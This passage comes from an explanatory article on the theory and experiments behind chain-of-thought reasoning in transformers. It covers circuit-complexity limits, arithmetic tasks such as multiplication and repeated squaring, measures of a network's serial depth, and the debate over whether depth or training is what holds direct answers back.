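| About log *n* | At most what a computer with about log *n* bits of working memory can solve |
| About *n* | At least everything a finite-state machine can do, including some NC1-complete problems |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

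Merrill and Sabharwal know of no specific reasoning problem for which about log *n* steps would help. Li and colleagues explain why short chains add so little. If a model writes ten binary tokens, there are 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the one whose every token matches what the model would have written. With log₂ *n* such tokens, there are only *n* chains to check, so extra width can replace the written steps. With *n* tokens, there are 2ⁿ chains, too many for a circuit of polynomial size to check. On this theory, a chain of thought adds power only if it gets substantially longer as the problem grows.

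### Bracketed sums and linear equations

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies the argument to school mathematics. Its first task is to evaluate an expression with brackets and the four basic operations. The arithmetic is modulo a prime number *p*, so only the remainder after division by *p* counts. For example, if *p* is 7, then 5 + 4 is 2. This makes every number a single token and removes long numbers and carries, so any difficulty comes from the structure of the expression.

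They prove that if TC0 and NC1 differ, then for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on the network's width, there is a length at which a network answering directly must get some expression wrong. The proof relies on the fact that bracketed arithmetic can encode logic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "*x* and *y*" is *x* × *y*, "not *x*" is 1 − *x*, and "*x* or *y*" is 1 − (1 − *x*) × (1 − *y*). A network that could evaluate every bracketed expression could therefore evaluate every logical formula, which is an NC1-complete problem.

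A transformer with five layers and a fixed width can evaluate expressions of any length if it writes out the steps. Each step copies the expression with one operation carried out. Modulo 7, for example, (2 + 3) × (6 − 4) becomes 5 × (6 − 4), then 5 × 2, then 3. For systems of linear equations, Feng and colleagues prove the same impossibility for direct answers, and show that four layers are enough if the model eliminates the variables one at a time in writing. In experiments on these two tasks and two others, models that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, while models trained on enough worked examples learned to write correct solutions and could also solve longer problems than those in training.

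*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* argues that this account leaves out a model's uncertainty about which task to perform, and that a chain of thought mainly settles which path the reasoning should take. The two explanations are compatible, but in a word problem with only three operations, uncertainty about the path is the more likely cause of failure.

### Four tasks with and without written steps

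Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers of different depths from scratch on four tasks, with new random problems at every training step. They compared training with a chain of thought to training on answers alone. A chain also gives the network more information about the method, so they added a third condition, "hint", in which the network had to predict the intermediate results at earlier positions but could not write them down and read them back.

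| Task | What the chain contains | Theoretical status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers modulo 7 | Running totals | In TC0 | Shallow networks with hints do well at moderate lengths; the chain helps more on long inputs |
| Combining rearrangements of five objects | The arrangement so far | NC1-complete | Mostly about 20% without a chain, which is chance level; only networks with a chain do well |
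| Repeated squaring modulo a prime | Each square in turn | Believed serial, under conditions the experiment does not quite meet | Hard to learn without a chain; one layer is enough with it |
| Evaluating a circuit gate by gate | The value of each gate | As hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time | Much better with a chain, especially in shallow networks |

In the chain-of-thought condition, Li and colleagues gave the network the correct chain and measured how often it predicted every token in it. If anything, this score is slightly too low, because a network can reach the right answer despite a mistake in its working. The hint condition makes it unlikely that the chain helped only by providing more training information. But a network that fails with hints may have enough layers for the task and still not have found the right weights. Repeated squaring shows that this can happen even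 on a task chosen for its difficulty.

### Repeated squaring and its shortcut

Start with 7 and repeatedly square the number, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The squares are 49, 2,401, 6,084, 576 and 5,041, and the results are

49, 78, 24, 71, 92.

The steps can be combined, although each seems to need the one before. Squaring a number five times is the same as raising it to the power 2⁵ = 32, so the last result is 7³² modulo 101. In general, the result after *k* squarings is 7 to the power 2ᵏ, modulo 101. Because 101 is prime, Fermat's little theorem implies that 7¹⁰⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101, so adding or removing multiples of 100 in the exponent doesn't change the result.

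This lets us skip most of the steps. For a thousand squarings, the exponent is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which leaves a remainder of 76 when divided by 100. The answer is therefore 7⁷⁶ modulo 101, and 76 = 64 + 8 + 4. The sequence above already contains 7⁴ = 78 and 7⁸ = 24, and squaring 92 gives 7⁶⁴ = 81. Their product, 81 × 24 × 78, is 31 modulo 101. Including the work of finding 76, this takes about twenty multiplications instead of a thousand. An even simpler shortcut works for small numbers. The sequence returns to 78 after 22 squarings and then repeats every 20, so the thousandth result is the same as the twentieth.

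The exponent shortcut still works when the modulus is a product of two primes, but only for someone who knows the primes. For 10,403 = 101 × 103, the exponent wraps around at 100 × 102 = 10,200. Finding 10,200 from 10,403 alone is as hard as finding the factors, because anyone who has it can calculate the sum of the primes, 10,403 + 1 − 10,200 = 204, and easily work out the primes from their sum and product. Nobody has published a practical way to find this number for a modulus with hundreds of digits and unknown factors. Cryptographers rely on this to build puzzles that should take a set amount of time to solve however many computers work on them. The belief that there is no other shortcut is well tested but unproven.

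Li and colleagues used primes below 1,000, so both shortcuts were available. A shallow network could in principle count the squarings, find the position in the cycle and look up the result. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not fully meet the conditions of the hardness assumption. The networks struggled with this task without a chain, which shows that they did not learn the shortcut but is not evidence that the task needs many layers.

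### Long chains that need only a few rounds

Many arithmetic chains need far fewer sequential steps than they appear to. Adding 64 numbers one at a time takes 63 sequential additions, but adding them in pairs takes six rounds, and adding a million numbers this way takes only twenty. Circuits with majority gates can add any number of integers in constant depth.

Steps in a chain of mixed operations can also be merged. If *x* is the running value, "times 3, plus 5" turns it into 3*x* + 5. Applying "times 2, minus 1" to that result gives 2(3*x* + 5) − 1 = 6*x* + 9, which is the single step "times 6, plus 9". Any two neighbouring steps of this kind merge into one step of the same kind, so a chain of 64 also takes six rounds. The rearrangements of five objects in Li and colleagues' experiment merge in the same way, because one rearrangement followed by another is itself a rearrangement. They are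 harder than addition because their order matters, so counting how often each one occurs does not give the answer.

Li and colleagues point out that the earlier proofs that fixed-depth transformers fall within TC0 rely on the fact that multiplying and dividing long numbers are problems in TC0. Hesse, Allender and Barrington gave the full version of this result in 2002. Even long division, which looks serial as taught in school, can be done in parallel at constant depth. By a rough count, adding the 81 partial products of two 9-digit numbers in pairs takes seven rounds, plus a few more for the carries, so a network with dozens of layers should have enough depth to multiply them. Yet the models that Kreitner and colleagues tested seem to have failed at about four digits by four, so the cause must be something other than depth. The training view offers one possible explanation.

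In a later paper (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that transformers whose depth grows in proportion to log *n*, where *n* is the input length, can simulate any finite-state machine and determine whether two points in a graph are connected. Fixed-depth transformers can do neither under the usual assumptions. Because log *n* grows so slowly, a few more layers can be enough to handle these tasks for inputs of realistic length.

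He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, measured how much a few more layers help. Their main task was to combine a series of random elements of the group A5, which has the same structure as the 60 rotations that leave a regular icosahedron looking unchanged. As with rearrangements, the order matters. They trained small transformers to answer without a chain of thought, gave them the correct running result at every position during training, and recorded how many elements each network could combine correctly. The last column gives the number of rounds that merging in pairs would take.

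| Layers | Elements followed without a chain | Rounds of pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 | 3 |
| 4 | About 30 | 5 |
| 8 | About 110 | 7 |

These figures show a limit that clearly depends on depth. He and colleagues interpret it as the number of sequential steps that fit into one pass, but 110 elements in eight layers is almost 14 per layer, so the network can hardly be applying them one at a time. Doubling the number of layers nearly quadrupled the number of elements the networks could handle, which suggests that they learned to merge groups of elements in parallel.

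With a chain that recorded each running result, the networks were right every time on inputs of up to 128 elements, the longest tested. When He and colleagues replaced the finished chain with meaningless text, accuracy dropped to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Of the experiments, this one best supports the depth view, because theory predicts that the task is hard and the networks had plenty of training on it.

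Other results from the same experiments fit this view less well. Networks trained to write down only every *k*-th running result stayed at chance level, although combining a few elements per step should be easy for a four-layer network that can handle thirty without a chain. Networks without a chain also reached only 25% on the longest inputs for a related group, even though a shallow method exists for that group. He and colleagues say the networks did not learn this method during training.

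The large models failed much earlier. Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters received the A5 problem in words, with a full list of what each rotation does. Without a chain of thought, none scored above 3%, even with four rotations, which can be combined in two rounds of pairing. They did equally badly on two groups for which shallow circuits are enough. Depth cannot be the obstacle there, since a trained network with two layers can follow twice as many elements. With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B solved 62% of the problems with four rotations and 29% of those with eight.

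### What the proofs assume

Most of these impossibility results depend on the unproven assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. The limit that He and colleagues describe as known for A5 must also depend on it for networks with log *n* precision, because combining elements of A5 is NC1-complete. If the two classes were equal, shallow circuits could combine these elements perfectly. Few theorists expect the classes to be equal, so this assumption is probably the argument's smallest weakness.

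In 2024, Chen, Peng and Wu proved a limit for multi-layer transformers that needs no such assumption. Their task is a chain of look-ups, where the transformer uses the entry it finds in one table to find an entry in the next. A transformer with *L* layers cannot complete a chain of *L* look-ups unless its width grows as a power of the input length. This result is close to the intuition behind the depth view, that each step depending on the last needs its own layer. It is also compatible with GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on chains of up to ten look-ups, since a large model has many more than ten layers.

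The number of written steps a calculation needs depends partly on which simplified version of attention a theorist chooses. In "hard" attention, each attention operation picks out one position instead of averaging over many. Amiri and colleagues proved in 2025 that a transformer with hard attention needs a number of written steps at least proportional to the input length just to determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. With averaging attention and enough precision, the same problem is in TC0. Real attention lies somewhere between these two versions.

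A more serious limitation is that the theorems are about growing inputs. Feng and colleagues prove that a network of given depth fails at some length, but not at which length. They also note that a large enough network of constant depth can solve the same tasks at any fixed size, and their theorem shows only that the required width grows faster than any polynomial. For problems in NC1, log *n* rounds are enough, which is about twenty for a million inputs. A network with dozens of layers could therefore be deep enough for every bracketed expression that fits into its input, depending on how many layers each round takes.

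The theory also does not explain the most familiar benefit of a chain of thought. Li and colleagues argue that a chain that does not lengthen as inputs grow adds nothing to the class of problems a transformer can solve. But the largest PaLM model more than doubled its score on word problems requiring only a few operations when it wrote out its steps. That gain must come from limits of the particular trained model. On harder mathematics, He and colleagues found similar losses when they erased the chain. Scores for several open reasoning models fell by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition problems and a broader benchmark. They interpret the remaining score as the share of problems the models could solve without serial computation. But nobody knows how well an ideal shallow network would do on these benchmarks, so the size of the drop does not show how much of it is due to depth.

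A proof of impossibility may apply only to rare inputs. He and colleagues distinguish tasks where every shallow circuit must fail on some inputs from tasks where it must fail on a fixed share of them. A shallow method can be almost perfect on the first kind. In long additions, a network that uses only the two columns to the right of each digit gets nearly every carry right. On A5, by contrast, shallow circuits do no better than guessing on random inputs that are long enough, under the usual assumptions.

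### Measuring the depth of real networks

The proofs treat depth as "some constant", so they can't be used to compare two actual models. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) replaces the constant with a number. The paper represents a network as a circuit whose gates either combine two numbers, as in addition or multiplication, or apply a function to one number. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between points that a person could read, such as written tokens, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the network. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit in practice, but any circuit of reasonable size that computes the function gives an upper bound on the opaque serial depth.

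They illustrate the calculation with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight (1) and applies a function (1), for a depth of 2. Each unit in the second multiplies four values by weights (1), adds the products in pairs (2) and applies a function (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies (1) and adds (2) but applies no function, for a depth of 3. The total is 9. The measure counts two rounds of addition rather than the three steps needed to add four products one at a time, so it already accounts for the shortcut of adding in pairs.

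For Google's Gemma 3 models, the upper bounds on depth range from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. A model 27 times as large is thus only about 2.6 times as deep. Text length has little effect, accounting for 340 of the 11,662 in the largest version even at the maximum length.

Circuits must be kept to a reasonable size because a giant table of all inputs and answers would make any calculation shallow. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the size to be polynomial in the number of parameters, which has a clear meaning only for a family of growing networks. Redwood Research sets a fixed limit of 10²⁶ gates, each able to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. It counts written tokens as readable if the model originally learned to produce them by imitating text or other material that people can understand, and if its developers have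 not since added new kinds of token or changed the model to treat the old ones as a different type of data. Tokens still count as readable if later training makes the text hard to follow, so the measure describes the architecture and not the quality of the reasoning.

For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *d* numbers and a text of *S* tokens, Redwood Research gives the approximation

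depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. With 100 layers, vectors of 16,384 numbers and 131,072 tokens, this is 100 × (56 + 17 + 17) = 9,000. Doubling the width adds 400 and doubling the text adds 100, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the total. A depth of 9,000 does not mean that the model can do 9,000 sums in a row. Each layer accounts for 90, and most of that goes into adding up the products inside its own matrix multiplications. The figure is a ceiling on what the architecture permits, and training determines how much of it a model can use for a particular calculation.

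Redwood Research found that depth has grown slowly in models with published weights, and that none of those that reason in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000. OpenAI does not publish its models' architecture, but its chief scientist has said that its current models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Redwood Research notes that this could still make Astra two or three times as deep as the models just before it. Gould, Ward and colleagues found that the length of the tasks models can do without a chain of thought doubles roughly every year. If that rate held over the three and a half years between GPT-4 and Astra, task length grew about elevenfold while depth at most doubled. Task length is not a count of serial steps, but greater depth alone seems unlikely to explain so large an increase.

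## The view that training, not depth, is the obstacle

A network with dozens of layers seems to have enough depth to multiply two nine-digit numbers, yet the large models of 2025 mostly failed at around four digits by four. Supporters of the training view attribute this gap to how networks learn their weights. Training uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly makes small changes that reduce the error on the current examples. It can get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change increases the error although far better weights exist elsewhere. As a result, a model can fail at a calculation that its architecture could handle.

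Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest that keeps these two things apart. Contestants try to build the smallest transformer that adds ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. One category is for weights that people set by hand, the other for weights that a general training method learned from data. A hand-coded entry proves that the architecture can represent addition, whether or not gradient descent would find those weights. But training can find very small solutions too. When Papailiopoulos gave the task to two coding agents, Claude Code trained a network with 6,080 parameters and Codex one with 1,644, and later contestants have needed far fewer. The models that failed at direct addition in Nye and colleagues' experiments had at least 2 million. (Contestants may choose how to write the numbers, which makes a large difference.)

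### A multiplication in full

Most of the evidence for the training view concerns multiplication. The product 4,732 × 8,615 has sixteen partial products, one for each pair of digits:

| | 8 (thousands) | 6 (hundreds) | 1 (tens) | 5 (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (thousands) | 32 | 24 | 4 | 20 |
| 7 (hundreds) | 56 | 42 | 7 | 35 |
| 3 (tens) | 24 | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 (units) | 16 | 12 | 2 | 10 |

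Each partial product belongs to one column of the answer. The 7 and the 6 both stand for hundreds, for example, so their product, 42, counts ten-thousands. Number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let *s*ₖ be the sum of the partial products in column *k*, and *r*ₖ the carry that leaves it. The running sum of the column is then

*ĉ*ₖ = *s*ₖ + *r*ₖ₋₁.

Its last digit goes into the answer, and the rest is the carry *r*ₖ.

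| Column | Partial products | Their sum | Carry in | Running sum | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 15 + 2 | 17 | 1 | 18 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 35 + 3 + 12 | 50 | 1 | 51 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 + 7 + 18 + 16 | 61 | 5 | 66 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 + 42 + 24 | 70 | 6 | 76 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 24 + 56 | 80 | 7 | 87 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 32 | 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

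From the bottom up, the digits read 40,766,180.

The digit in column 0 depends on one partial product. The digit in column 3 depends on the four in its own column and, through the carries, the six to its right. The digit in column 4 can depend on thirteen of the sixteen. Changing 4,732 to 4,733 makes the product 40,774,795 and raises the digit in column 4 from 6 to 7. The changed digit appears in none of that column's partial products, so it affects column 4 only through the carry.

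These steps take little depth, as expected of a problem in TC0. Each column has at most four partial products, so adding them in pairs takes two rounds, and the carries take a few more. But the network has to learn which digits to bring together for each column.

### Removing the written steps gradually

Nye and colleagues found that a model trained with a scratchpad gained nothing when they abruptly switched it to direct answers. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, instead removed the reasoning steps a few at a time during training, a method called implicit chain of thought.

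They wrote all numbers with the units digit first. For 12 × 34, the question is "2 1 × 4 3", the working is "8 4 + 0 6 3" (48 plus 360) and the answer is "8 0 4". They first trained the model to write the working and the answer. Next they deleted the first token of the working, the 8, from the training examples and continued training. Then they deleted the 4, and so on, until the answer followed directly after the question. If *x* is the question, *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ the working and *y* the answer, then after *s* deletions the training minimises

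−log *P*(*y*, *z*ₛ₊₁, …, *z*ₘ | *x*).

The number of deleted tokens grew by eight with each epoch, or pass through the training data. The working for two four-digit numbers has 46 tokens, so it disappears in about six epochs. For two nine-digit numbers, it has 246 tokens and takes about 31 epochs.

The main experiments used GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters, with 808,000 training problems for each size of multiplication. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly correct. MathGLM is a family of models that Yang and colleagues trained on arithmetic in 2023. GPT-4 had no special training and received five worked examples in its prompt.

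| Model | Training or prompting | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Written steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-2 Small | Answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Small | Steps removed gradually | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
| MathGLM-2B | Answers only | 95 | 90 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | Written steps | 77 | 44 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Direct answer | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

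The comparison between the second and third rows is the best single piece of evidence for the training view. Both models have 12 layers and answer without written steps. One gets every nine-digit product wrong and the other gets 99% right, so a lack of depth cannot explain the failure. Memorisation cannot explain the success either, because the training problems covered at most 1% of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and practically none of the nine-digit pairs.

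The procedure is delicate, however. Each deletion suddenly changes what the model has to predict, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimiser, the part of the training program that uses past weight changes to set the size of new ones, whenever they deleted a token. In about 2% of cases they also deleted one or more extra tokens, to prepare the model for the next stage. On seven-digit numbers, accuracy collapsed and never fully recovered if they left out either measure or deleted sixteen tokens per epoch. Accuracy was also much lower when they deleted from the end of the working. They suspect that the model can spread the early steps over all the positions of the question, but would have to fit the last steps into the few positions just before the answer. Even with the full procedure, one nine-digit run solved the task while another, which differed only in its random seed, failed.

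*Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) used an earlier method, which trained an additional network to imitate the internal vectors of a model that wrote its steps. It reached 97% on four-digit numbers but only 10% on five-digit ones. Deleting tokens is simpler and works much better, but on eleven-digit numbers GPT-2 Small still needed some of the steps. It scored over 70% with enough of them removed to make it four times as fast. Deng and colleagues attribute this limit to the model's capacity. Training time may also have been a factor, because they stopped each run after 24 hours on one processor, and the length of the written steps grows roughly with the square of the number of digits.

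Gradually removing the written steps during training helped less with word problems. On GSM8K, Mistral 7B scored 38% after training on answers only, 51% after gradual removal and 68% with written steps. For Phi-3, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, the figures were 28%, 31% and 74%. Gradual removal may have recovered so little of the loss because the steps vary from one word problem to the next, whereas every multiplication of a given size uses the same steps in the same order.

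### How a two-layer network multiplies

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked for the smallest network that could learn to multiply two four-digit numbers through gradual removal. It had two layers, each with four parallel attention heads. They trained it from scratch on 80,800 problems, with the units digit first, and it got all 1,000 test problems right. When trained on answers alone, the same network got fewer than 1% right.

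Two tests showed that the networks worked differently. Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the question at a time and measured how much the network's score for each answer digit changed. In the successful network, the middle answer digits responded to the question digits they should depend on, but many of these dependencies were missing in the other network. They also estimated the running sum *ĉ*ₖ from the vectors in the second layer with a linear probe, a simple formula that multiplies each number in a vector by a fitted weight and adds the results. The estimates were much more accurate for the successful network. Since *ĉ*ₖ contains everything that column *k* contributes to the answer, this suggests that the successful network had done the necessary addition.

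In the first layer of the successful network, each head attends to just two digits, one from each factor, and stores information about the pair at the current position. Much of this happens while the network is still processing the question. In the second layer, at the position where the network must produce an answer digit, the heads attend to the earlier positions that hold the pairs needed for that digit.

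To compute the third digit from the right in the worked example, the network needs 2 × 6, 3 × 1 and 7 × 5. In the attention pattern that Bai and colleagues describe, the first layer stores the first two pairs when it reaches the 6 of 8,615 and the third when it reaches the 5. At the position of the first answer digit, it also stores 3 × 5 and 2 × 1, which determine most of the carry. The second layer collects all five pairs. These steps form a shallow tree, with digits at the bottom, pairs in the middle and one answer digit at the top.

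A head outputs a weighted average of the vectors for the two digits rather than storing their product. These averages form clusters, one for each value of one digit, and each cluster has the same internal pattern for the values of the other. Later parts of the network can therefore identify the pair and compute the product. In the last layer, the even answer digits lie at the corners of one pentagon and the odd digits at the corners of a parallel one. Parity and position on the pentagon together identify the digit, just as the remainders after division by 2 and by 5 determine a number's last digit. The network trained on answers alone has no visible pattern of this kind.

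### Why ordinary training stalls

Bai and colleagues also tracked the error on each answer digit during ordinary training. The network soon learned the two rightmost digits and the leading digit, and later the third digit from the right. It never learned the four digits after the leading one (0766 in 40,766,180). By then those four were the only remaining source of error, so all further training was aimed at them, but their error did not fall. The network got about 81% of individual digits right but almost no complete answers, and training for 60 epochs instead of 13 did not help. A network with 12 layers and eight heads stalled the same way.

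Related experiments support the same conclusion. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports that transformers trained to multiply a 50-digit number by a single digit learn the answer from both ends at once. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) finds that transformers multiplying five-digit numbers by one digit learn each answer digit semi-independently. If these findings hold, learning the easy digits does little to help a network learn the hard ones.

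The arithmetic may explain why gradient descent makes so little progress on the middle digits. Column 3 of the worked example adds 20, 7, 18 and 16. A network that has learned to add only three of these numbers still predicts the last digit of the total poorly, so learning part of the method hardly reduces its error. The digits at the ends don't have this problem, because one or two partial products give most of the answer.

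Bai and colleagues then gave the network a second objective, to predict the running sums. They attached a linear formula to two heads in the second layer and trained it, together with the network, to output the running sum at each answer position. For 4,732 × 8,615, the targets are 10, 18, 51, 66, 76, 87, 40 and 4. The total loss was

*L* = *L*(answer) + *λ* × (mean squared error of the predicted running sums),

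where *λ* sets the weight of the second objective. With this addition, the two-layer network reached 99% without ever training on written steps. Squared error gives credit for near misses. Leaving out the 7 in column 3 gives 59 instead of 66, which is already much better than a random guess, so each partial product the network learns to include reduces the loss.

This experiment is strong evidence that two layers are enough and that the usual training objective was the obstacle. It doesn't show that a network can discover multiplication from answers alone. The running sums are intermediate results, and Bai and colleagues had to know the method to supply them. They acknowledge that their own objective is specific to this task.

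Their statement that larger models do not help is too strong. They tried only one larger network, on the same 80,800 problems. Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 Small also has 12 layers, and it reached 29% after pretraining on text and then training on the answers alone to ten times as many multiplication problems. A 100-million-parameter version of MathGLM got 80% of four-digit products right, and the 2-billion-parameter version got 95%. According to Deng and colleagues, the MathGLM training data mixed shorter and longer problems. They also cite Shen and colleagues (2023), who used such a mixture to teach GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits. Neither the MathGLM models nor Shen and colleagues' model was trained on written steps for these results. Models may learn from short problems some of what they would learn from written steps, since multiplying by a single digit is one row of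 long multiplication.

Zichao Wei's *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) rejects Bai and colleagues' diagnosis that ordinary training fails to learn "long-range dependencies", or links between distant digits. Wei argues that multiplication has such links only when the numbers are written in a row and the answer must be produced in a fixed number of steps. He placed the partial products of two binary numbers on a grid and trained a 321-parameter network to update each cell from its immediate neighbours. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network multiplied numbers of up to 4,096 bits without error in the tests.

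This success depends on a good deal of help. The grid already contains every partial product when the network starts, so the network only has to add and carry. Wei also trained it on single steps of the known method, which is another way of supplying intermediate results. The network repeats its update about as many times as the numbers have bits, 4,106 times for the longest, which a transformer that answers directly cannot do. His result supports the claim that the way numbers are written can make multiplication easy or hard to learn, but the network still relies on intermediate steps, even though it doesn't write them out.

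### Tokens, digit order and position

Even addition depends heavily on how a model receives the numbers. Liu and Low (2023), in *Goat*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, on about a million synthetic arithmetic problems. They trained it to give direct answers to additions of up to 16 digits, in the usual order. These are the percentages of exact answers, with GPT-4 for comparison:

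| Digits in the two numbers | GPT-4 | Goat |
|---|---|---|
| 8 + 8 | 92.1 | 97.8 |
| 16 + 8 | 9.4 | 97.1 |
| 16 + 16 | 94.1 | 97.6 |

The number of steps does not explain GPT-4's failure in the middle row, because adding an 8-digit number to a 16-digit one is no harder than adding two 16-digit numbers. Liu and Low suggest that the cause may be tokenisation, the way a model's software splits text into tokens. GPT-4, like GPT-5, receives long numbers in groups of three digits from the left. A 16-digit number therefore ends in a group of one digit and an 8-digit number in a group of two, so the groups do not line up as they would if the numbers were the same length. LLaMA receives every digit as a separate token, so it does not have this problem.

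Liu and Low credit Goat's accuracy mainly to these single-digit tokens. They fine-tuned Bloom, OPT, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia on the same data, and all of these models, which split numbers irregularly, struggled with addition. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models also differ in what they learned before fine-tuning. A cleaner test would change only the tokens. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) comes closer to this. It trains small transformers from scratch on four-digit multiplication, without a chain of thought, and concludes that separators between the digits are what make the carries learnable in a single pass.

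Single-digit tokens were not enough for multiplication. Liu and Low called a task "learnable" if the model reached high accuracy on direct answers within a set amount of training, and "unlearnable" if it didn't. Multiplying a long number by one digit was learnable, but accuracy on four-digit by four-digit products stayed at zero. When Goat wrote out its steps for these products, its accuracy rose to 96.9%. A year later, Deng and colleagues taught a model about a sixtieth of LLaMA's size to answer the same kind of problem directly. The task had been unlearnable only under one way of training, as Liu and Low's own results had already suggested. Their model learned to give direct products of two-digit numbers with about 90% accuracy after nearly ten epochs of training on every possible pair, though it needed only one epoch with written steps.

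Digit order matters because a model that writes the units first can compute each carry when it reaches that column, with help from the digits already written, instead of computing all the carries at the start. In the worked example, the partial products in column 1 add up to 17. The carry from column 0 is at most 8, so the running sum is between 17 and 25. Once the model has written the digit 8, the sum must be 18 and the carry into column 2 must be 1, so the model no longer needs the product 2 × 5. Bai and colleagues note that this product plays a relatively minor role when their network predicts the third digit.

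An answer written in reverse order therefore serves partly as its own intermediate working. Deng et al. and Bai et al. both reversed the digits, so their results do not show that the same networks could write the product starting with the leftmost digit, as general-purpose models normally do.

A model also has to know which digits belong in the same column. McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) argue in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* that this is harder for transformers than the addition itself. A transformer usually receives each token's position in the whole text, which doesn't directly show whether a digit stands for tens or hundreds. McLeish and colleagues added learned vectors, called Abacus Embeddings, for each digit's position within its number. When numbers are written with the units first, the units digits of both numbers and of the answer get the same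 vector, the tens digits get the next one, and so on.

They trained transformers with these vectors for one day on a single graphics card, using numbers of up to 20 digits. In each batch, they started the count at a random value from 1 to 100, so that the networks learned vectors for places far beyond the twentieth. A standard transformer with the vectors then solved 92.9% of additions with longer numbers, up to 100 digits. A version that also ran its layers twice and fed the question back in at each layer reached 99.1%. Earlier methods had worked only unreliably, on numbers up to about two and a half times as long as those in training. With one of them, networks that differed only in their random seed ranged from nearly perfect at 100 digits to scoring zero at 90.

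### How far the evidence reaches

McLeish and colleagues also trained networks to multiply numbers of up to 15 digits. With the new position vectors, direct answers became nearly perfect across this range, without any written steps in training. The networks had four layers and ran them four times. This result helps test the training view, because most other successes with multiplication relied on intermediate results at some point. Deng and colleagues trained on written steps before deleting them, Bai and colleagues supplied running sums, and Wei supplied single steps. The mixed-length training that Deng and colleagues cite also did without intermediate results. Such results make the method much easier to find, but they are apparently not necessary.

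However, these are all specialised models. McLeish and colleagues did not experiment with ordinary language, and they note that a general-purpose model would have to handle both text and numbers. It is also unclear how often a general model's training text contains arithmetic in a form that teaches a method. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained an 86-million-parameter model from scratch on calculations written out from left to right in Indonesian. They report that it first learned to follow the procedure and later began to retrieve intermediate results without working through the steps, although no steps had been deleted from its training text. But the model learned to write its working before each answer, so its score of over 80% on new problems does not measure direct arithmetic.

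The skills also transfer poorly. Goat's accuracy at addition fell steadily once the numbers exceeded the 16 digits it had trained on. McLeish and colleagues' networks could extend addition to numbers several times longer than those in training, but not multiplication. For each size of multiplication, Deng and colleagues trained only on numbers of exactly that length. Someone who knows long multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length, but these networks seem to have learned circuits for a particular range of sizes, and each new range or operation may need its own training.

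The training view makes a narrower claim about serial tasks. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that gradual removal works for parity, the task of deciding whether a selected set of bits contains an odd number of 1s. The proof arranges the working as a tree and removes one level at a time, so *k* bits need only about log₂ *k* stages. Parity is a relatively easy case because a shallow circuit can compute it. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) tests harder tasks by training four-layer transformers to follow simple machines whose state changes with every input symbol, for 15, 20 or 25 steps. For some of these machines, the order of the symbols matters. After gradual removal, networks often answered almost perfectly without writing any states, although other runs did no better than chance.

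Steps of this kind can be merged in pairs, so 25 of them take five rounds, and completing them with four layers does not show that a network has escaped the depth limit. Training on answers alone often fails to find such shortcuts, but gradually removing written steps during training can lead a network to them. Cryptographers believe that repeated squaring has no shortcut when the factors of the modulus are unknown. If a calculation has no shortcut, better training cannot make a fixed number of layers carry out ever longer versions of it.

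## The view that the need shrinks as models improve

The largest PaLM model, which had no special training in arithmetic, solved almost six times as many multi-operation word problems without writing out the steps as the 62-billion-parameter version. Supporters of the capability view expect this progress to continue, with each stronger model able to do harder calculations directly.

On this view, a model could become stronger through more layers, more data or a better training method, so much of the evidence for it fits the depth view or the training view equally well. Its distinct prediction is that models should get better at answering directly as their general ability rises, even if nobody deletes steps from training examples or supplies running sums.

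### Sums of two to sixteen numbers

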